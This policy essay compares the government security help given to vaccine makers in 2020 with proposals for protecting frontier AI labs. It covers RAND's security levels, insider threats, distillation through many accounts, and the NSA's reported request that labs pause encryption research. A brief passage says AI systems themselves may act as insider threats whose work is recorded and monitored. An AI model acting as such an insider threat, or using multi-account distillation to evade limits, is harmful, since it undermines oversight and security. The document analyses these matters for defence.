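In 2020, the American services mostly looked for hackers trying to break in from outside. Guarding against insiders, for example through the background checks that Moderna's contract required, was a small part of the work. It would have to be a bigger part of protecting an AI lab, as the discovery of a recording device in OpenAI's offices suggested.

Companies have found it hard to promise protection against their own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. By July 2026 the company was recommending that developers of the most powerful future models restrict even their chief executives. But this recommendation was for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could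 not commit to following such recommendations alone.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights would never be secure unless a company cut the number of people authorised to access them to a few dozen at most. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. A government could help to vet the people who keep their access, but it can't decide for a lab how many people that should be.

Customers are a harder problem for AI developers than for vaccine developers. Pfizer could sell a dose without giving the buyer access to its manufacturing process, but an AI developer's customers can use the answers they buy for distillation, which means training another model on them. Meserole told Congress that this transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a rival distills a model this way and releases the result openly, criminals can use those abilities too.

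Distillation weakens the precedent most clearly. RAND had already listed it in 2024 among the ways to steal a model, and suggested, among other defences, limiting how much anyone could use a model with the same login details. Attackers could get round such a limit by spreading requests across many accounts, as the American agencies' September 2026 advisory described. A CISA scan of the lab's network would find nothing wrong, because the lab's systems would be working as intended. Of the 2020 services, only the exchange of warnings between companies would help much.

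### When the company may be the better hacker

Vaccine companies needed help from agencies that knew far more about hacking than they did, but AI developers may now know more than the agencies in some areas. According to Meserole, by June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and an OpenAI model had broken through a complex practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute. Meserole speaks for the companies, but he had little reason to exaggerate because he was trying to persuade Congress that these abilities had developed gradually and should not have been a surprise.

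A lab with such a model can search its own software for flaws that nobody has reported yet, so an outside scan for known flaws would add little. It still can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or get a warrant, so the NSA and the FBI would be as useful to it as they were to Moderna. The lab's suppliers may not have access to its best models, so they would still benefit from CISA's help. Foreign attackers are also using AI. Meserole said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of their attacks.

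An AI developer's own systems can also cause security incidents, which a vaccine could not. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and check the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, including both employees and AI systems. The 2020 programme did not address threats from the technology it was protecting.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether the services governments provided in 2020 would be enough to protect AI developers depends on the attacker. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They then estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method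 it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Leading state hackers carrying out standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
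| 5 | The most capable states carrying out top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, rules as strict as those for top-secret material |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

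RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, but it has since become more optimistic about securing data centres that run already trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, concludes that companies could build such data centres to level 5 using proven technology, including links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Their software would be fixed and their outside connections limited, which makes them a poor fit for everyday commercial use. RAND recommended them for national security work, emergency response and trials. Its next step was detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still needs testing in practice.

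In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to training methods and other know-how. The top two levels could require isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which would change how a lab works much more than securing one set of files would.

Companies have started using the levels in their own policies. In April 2026 Google adopted a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Level 2+ is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous future models will probably need security close to level 4, but this is another of the industry-wide recommendations that it can't promise to follow alone. More than 50 people from AI labs,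 chip suppliers, national security and other fields are helping to write a standard for level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 today. That is a commentator's estimate, and it may be too high, since level 3 security is supposed to stop insiders and the companies may not be able to.

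### What the 2020 services would add at each level

At levels 1 and 2, CISA's free scans would help because many attackers still rely on flaws that software makers have already fixed. RAND cited data showing that automated scans found known flaws or other security problems on about 40% of websites. Public advisories and lists of hostile servers would also help. A leading lab should already have its own versions of all this, so start-ups and suppliers would benefit most.

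A scan can also miss an old flaw on a computer it doesn't cover. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Hackers got in through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. A scan of the company's own internet addresses would probably not have included that computer.

At level 3, CISA's detailed reviews would be more valuable. An expert who spent a week studying a lab's systems might find a forgotten copy of the weights, or find that 400 people could download them when only 20 needed to. Network monitoring could catch a criminal group that had already got in. The FBI could investigate an employee suspected of theft, but the company would be mostly responsible for spotting that employee.

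Level 4 attackers may use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, which a scan for known flaws can't find. The most useful services at this level would be the NSA's warnings and searches of existing intelligence, like Overwatch. If the NSA warned a lab that a foreign service was preparing to attack it, the lab could restrict remote access and watch its systems more closely, even without knowing which flaw the hackers planned to use. But such warnings were rare in 2020, so a lab could not rely on getting one.

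At level 5, the attacker can try many methods, and closing one route leaves the others open. Suppose a state has three separate ways to steal a lab's weights (a known software flaw, a bribed employee and a compromised supplier), each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%, and it would still be 36% if scanning eliminated the software flaw. These numbers are invented, but they show why RAND wanted eight independent layers of security at this level. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. The 2020 programme offered vaccine companies advice and warnings, but it did not redesign their buildings or isolate their networks.

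Other RAND researchers doubted that voluntary help could protect AI labs from states. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways for governments and developers to improve security. It rated voluntary cooperation lowest for the security achieved, partly because such cooperation would reach only the companies that chose to take part. It credited only government-enforced standards with defending against states. Nobody has yet tried the four approaches on AI labs, so the ratings are judgements based on interviews and on the experience of other industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals. Most of the American help in 2020 was voluntary, although Moderna's contract required a security plan, which was a step towards enforcement.

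## What arrangements have been proposed for AI developers, and what control would they give the state?

Proposals for protecting AI developers range from free help that a company could refuse to a national project led by the government. Those that promise more protection generally give the state more say over what companies build, whom they employ and when they release a model. In 2020 this caused little trouble, because governments and vaccine makers both wanted a vaccine quickly. In 2026 the US government blacklisted one leading AI developer, forced it to withdraw two models and reportedly asked three labs to pause some of their research. A company that accepts government help now has to consider the government's other aims.

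### Help that a company can refuse

The lightest arrangement is close to what most vaccine companies got in 2020. Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe it as self-regulation and voluntary collaboration. The government would share intelligence, help write security standards and give labs more access to its programmes for penetration testing and employee vetting. In penetration testing, experts try to break into a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. In 2020, employee vetting came with contracts such as Moderna's, not with the free services.

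A lab would have no obligations in return, so the arrangement would most help companies that already wanted better security. The NSA seems to be building something similar. It has opened a Super Intelligence Security Center, which it says will defend American AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies.

### Specialists on call

A government needs experts to offer expert help, but *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that most of the people who could respond to an AI emergency, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, work outside government. Even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months, and a clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

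Josh Corman joined CISA four months into the pandemic and still had time to find hundreds of important suppliers. Starting work four months after a theft of model weights would be far too late, because the thief could make more copies on the first day.

The institute therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Their employers would have to release them for service at short notice and keep their jobs open. CISA also brought in outsiders in 2020, but it hired them after the emergency had begun.

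Companies might not cooperate, because they would probably need their experts during the same crisis in which the government wanted them. Experts might also have conflicts of interest. If hackers stole from one lab, the best available investigator might own shares in its main rival. Federal rules address such conflicts, but few people would sell their shares for six weeks of government work. Many AI experts in the United States are also not citizens and could not get a security clearance.

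The institute also suggests a cheaper option, in which agencies would keep outside experts on retainer under contracts that let them start work immediately. This would avoid some of the hiring problems, but the institute doubts it would fill every gap.

### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, proposes copying the vaccine programme directly. The goal would be an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one year. Laye drew on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could run AI development as it had run the Manhattan Project. They also found that private labs lacked the security to resist foreign spies. Laye concluded that the government should act as a "strategic security partner".

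Under Laye's plan, the government would define the goal, set tests for whether it has been reached, and pay for a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups. It would also coordinate computing power and protect the work from hostile states. Laye says little about what the companies would owe in return, but he wants the government to "manage achievements and public disclosures", which suggests that labs would lose some freedom to announce their own results.

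The plan combines public money with private research, as in 2020, but leaves out the government's huge advance orders. Those orders gave officials much of their influence, since a company selling 100 million doses had good reason to accept a security clause. AI developers have other customers and investors, so a grant to a start-up would give the government little influence over OpenAI or Google.

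Laye was also "certain" that his goal was achievable within a year. Operation Warp Speed is poor support for such confidence, because it backed several vaccines at once in case some failed. His plan would also speed up AI development. If labs neglect security because they are racing each other, a government programme that speeds up the race could worsen the problem it is supposed to solve.

### A partnership with duties on both sides

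*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much broader partnership. Philip Zelikow directed the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his co-author Eric Schmidt once ran Google. The partnership would mainly work out what hostile states and terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare defences. Private companies would do most of this work, because no government could match their money, staff and knowledge.

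The state would offer long-term contracts and help companies get building permits, electricity and chips. It would also share its expertise in guarding data, vetting people and catching spies. Data centres are easy for an enemy to find, and Zelikow and colleagues expected companies to look to governments to defend them actively. CISA's monitoring of vaccine companies' networks was modest by comparison.

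Companies would have to give up some of their best researchers' time and some of their computing power. They might also have duties to the public like those of early railways, which the law treated as "common carriers" with obligations to their customers. In the past, the US government has limited how far companies it supported could expand into related businesses, to stop them from using that support to crush competitors. Zelikow and colleagues thought similar limits might be necessary for AI.

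Zelikow and colleagues advised against relying too heavily on nationalisation or "blunt coercion". However, they argued that the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, already lets the president make firms take part and claim chips that other customers have ordered. A company negotiating with the government would know this. Zelikow and colleagues also doubted that government money could sustain the investment AI needs, so these powers could matter more for AI than they would have for vaccines.

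The proposal keeps the contracts used in 2020 but sets no end date. It also leaves civilian bodies in the lead: the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. One reason was that the leading labs employ people from many countries, who might be less willing to work for an American intelligence agency than for a project that protects several countries. In 2026 the United States moved away from this idea by giving the NSA a central role in testing models.

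### Standards with penalties

Mitch and colleagues also set out three arrangements that would hold companies to a common security standard.

| Arrangement | Who would run it | What a company would have to do | If it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a law from Congress | Register its models, submit a security plan and accept inspections and government penetration tests | Penalties, publicity and possibly a suspension of its operations |
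| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which buys for the government | Meet standards that depend on the planned use, pass an outside audit and report incidents | Loss of permission to sell to the government |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and others | Meet standards agreed with other companies, pass an outside audit and report incidents | Publicity and loss of its certificate |
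| Voluntary collaboration | No single body | Whatever it chose | Nothing |

Authorisation for federal use would work somewhat like Moderna's contract, which made a security plan a condition of the sale. Officials could not make the conditions too strict, because a company can decide not to sell to the government. Certification would be easier for companies to accept, but they would probably agree on weaker standards. Government enforcement would cover every high-risk developer, including those that did not want government business, and would cost the industry most.

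Mitch and colleagues studied seven security systems in other industries and found that they worked less well when any of four parts was weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks, and penalties. The free services the US offered in 2020 had at most one of these, a capable agency. CISA could tell a supplier about a serious flaw but could not require the supplier to fix it.

The researchers did not recommend one arrangement over the others. They thought officials who expect AI to become capable of catastrophic harm might see government-led rules as justified, while those who expect less severe harm might prefer industry certification or voluntary help.

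### A national project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI went furthest. They considered what the United States would need for a national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and wanted its builders to plan the security of data centres, suppliers and staff before starting work.

A government that led the project could impose the isolated buildings and strict vetting that RAND associates with its highest security levels. The companies would lose much of their freedom to decide who worked on the research and where they published it. The project would keep almost nothing of the voluntary approach of 2020 except the use of several agencies at once.

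The forecasters and policy experts in Laye's account gave a practical reason to doubt that a national project would work. A few private labs already employ most of the leading researchers, and some of them might leave if the government took charge. A national project would also leave the government in control of an extremely powerful system, whereas the vaccine programme ended with doses that the government distributed to the public. Protecting that system from China would not prevent American officials from misusing it.

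### What the government did to Anthropic

In 2020 the US government invested in some vaccine makers and bought from all the main ones. It also decided, through the Food and Drug Administration, whether they could sell their products. It therefore had plenty of power over them but rarely had a reason to use it against them. Its relations with AI developers in 2026 were much less friendly.

In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to stop using Anthropic's products and to make its vendors do the same, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It designated the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The term normally refers to the risk that a supplier might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos even though it belongs to the department that imposed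 the designation, according to Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). By April, Axios reported, the military was using Anthropic's tools more widely while arguing in court that they threatened national security.

The dispute exposes a weakness in RAND's proposal to authorise developers for federal use. A government that can refuse to deal with a lab because of poor security can also refuse because of an unrelated quarrel. If labs think they could pass a security audit and still be refused over such a quarrel, they will have less reason to pay for one.

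President Trump's order of 2 June set up the voluntary framework for testing models before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice.

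Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model, and that lawyers disputed the legal basis. The controls also hurt organisations that help with security. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access too, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions.

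The administration had not published the framework by October. Conner notes that this left outsiders unsure which models the framework covered and whether companies could still share models with other governments. In August lawmakers had already criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

A company may not learn the results when the government tests its model. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the June order calls for a classified process to measure what models can do in cyberattacks, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers. Keeping some results secret makes sense, since they could tell an attacker which model to steal. But in 2020 CISA automatically sent each vaccine company the results of its scans, while a lab that hands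 over a model for testing has no assurance that it will see the results.

### The reported request to pause encryption research

The clearest example of the conflict between protection and control involves encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. VandeHei did not know whether every company had agreed.

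The next day, Geo News carried a Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), in which two unnamed people said all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

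On 8 December the NSA said that it was not slowing AI and that it was working with AI labs against foreign threats (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked the labs to pause anything. The NSA's statement and the reports that it requested a pause could both be true, because a pause in one field need not slow AI as a whole. The NSA probably did make the request, since more than one news organisation reported it from its own sources.

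Even so, the pause may not have covered all cryptography. Anthropic published papers on another branch of the subject at the end of November, so either the request didn't cover that work or the company had finished it earlier.

VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. An agency that doubts a lab's defences can help improve them, or it can ask the lab to stop the research that spies want. Stopping the research was no use for vaccines, because there would have been no vaccine to give the public. An agency may find that option attractive for code-breaking research, especially if better defences would take years to build.

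The NSA also has its own interests, because it breaks foreign codes as well as helping to defend American networks. Seeing a lab's findings first would help it warn the public, but could also help it exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. The agency had no similar use for Moderna's manufacturing process in 2020. There is no public evidence that it has used the labs' findings to exploit weaknesses.

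The government did warn the public, in an announcement on 2 December. Three days later, a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI said that the announcement referred to weaknesses in widely used cryptography that the two companies had found and promptly reported (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

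Others put that argument more strongly. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research anyway and that nobody could keep "a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and outside experts also said controls on the research would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those figures are right and Chinese labs were working on the same problems, the pause could have used up most of the American lead in this field.

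Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government, saying on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when. VandeHei also approved of the government's approach, calling it "smart, proactive thinking", but he compared the NSA's private scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

### Does accepting protection give the state control?

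None of this shows that the companies lost their independence by accepting security help. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic as a dissatisfied customer, and the Commerce Department used export law. Either could have done the same to a company that had never spoken to the NSA.

The encryption request comes closer, because it followed information the labs had volunteered. Other companies may conclude that telling the NSA about a sensitive project could stop it. They might then report later or leave out details, which would make them harder to protect, because an agency can't easily search its intelligence for threats to a project it doesn't know about.

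CISA avoided much of this problem in 2020 because it could tell nervous suppliers that it was not a regulator. The NSA can't offer the same reassurance while it helps decide which models need testing. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in the summer, "We want access to all the models."

Passing the NSA's warnings through CISA, a civilian agency, as in 2020, would help. The NSA would still track foreign spies, but labs would deal mainly with people who had no interest in their code-breaking research. This would be slower than the British system, which relies on a single agency, and CISA is still short of staff.

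### Why the state might need some control

The main argument for imposing obligations on companies is that some will otherwise refuse help. In December 2020, more than a third of the most important vaccine organisations had still not signed up for a free scan. An AI lab might make the same choice for sensible business reasons, since it would pay the whole cost of better security while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind existing security rules created them because they believed market forces alone were not enough.

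Public support also gives the state a reason to ask for something in return. Zelikow and colleagues thought governments that invest in AI companies would gain a say in how the companies handle the risks. In 2020 Pfizer took no US government money to develop its vaccine and got easier security terms than Moderna. AI developers pay for most of their own research, so they could argue for similar treatment. But NSA analysts and FBI agents also cost the government money, and it is reasonable to expect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to meet basic standards before it gets their help.

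Some critics suspect that AI companies want government protection without the oversight. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said that some AI companies might not want the governance that applies to traditional defence companies, according to Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026). Defence contractors that hold secret material must accept government inspections, get clearances for staff who use it and limit foreign owners' influence.

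Applying all of these rules to a frontier lab would be expensive, partly because many of its researchers are foreign. It would not guarantee good security either, since Pentagon auditors found weaknesses at military research contractors. But a lab could accept inspections without requiring a clearance for every researcher, and the government would learn from them whether anyone had acted on its advice.

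The companies have not opposed all oversight. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes an Axios article of 2 December saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits on competition. It adds that they may simply want rules that keep out new competitors. Strict security standards could have that effect whatever the companies' motives, because an isolated data centre would be much harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. Matching requirements to a company's risk and its ability to meet them, as RAND's researchers recommended, would reduce the problem.

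Other objections concern people outside the industry. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have lobbied for critical-infrastructure status and for companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about US citizens. Boguslaw connects this lobbying to growing public mistrust of AI labs and their data centres. The information that CISA passed between vaccine companies in 2020 was mainly technical, such as server addresses and file signatures. AI labs need that kind of information to keep spies out of their networks, but they do not need personal information about protesters to do so.
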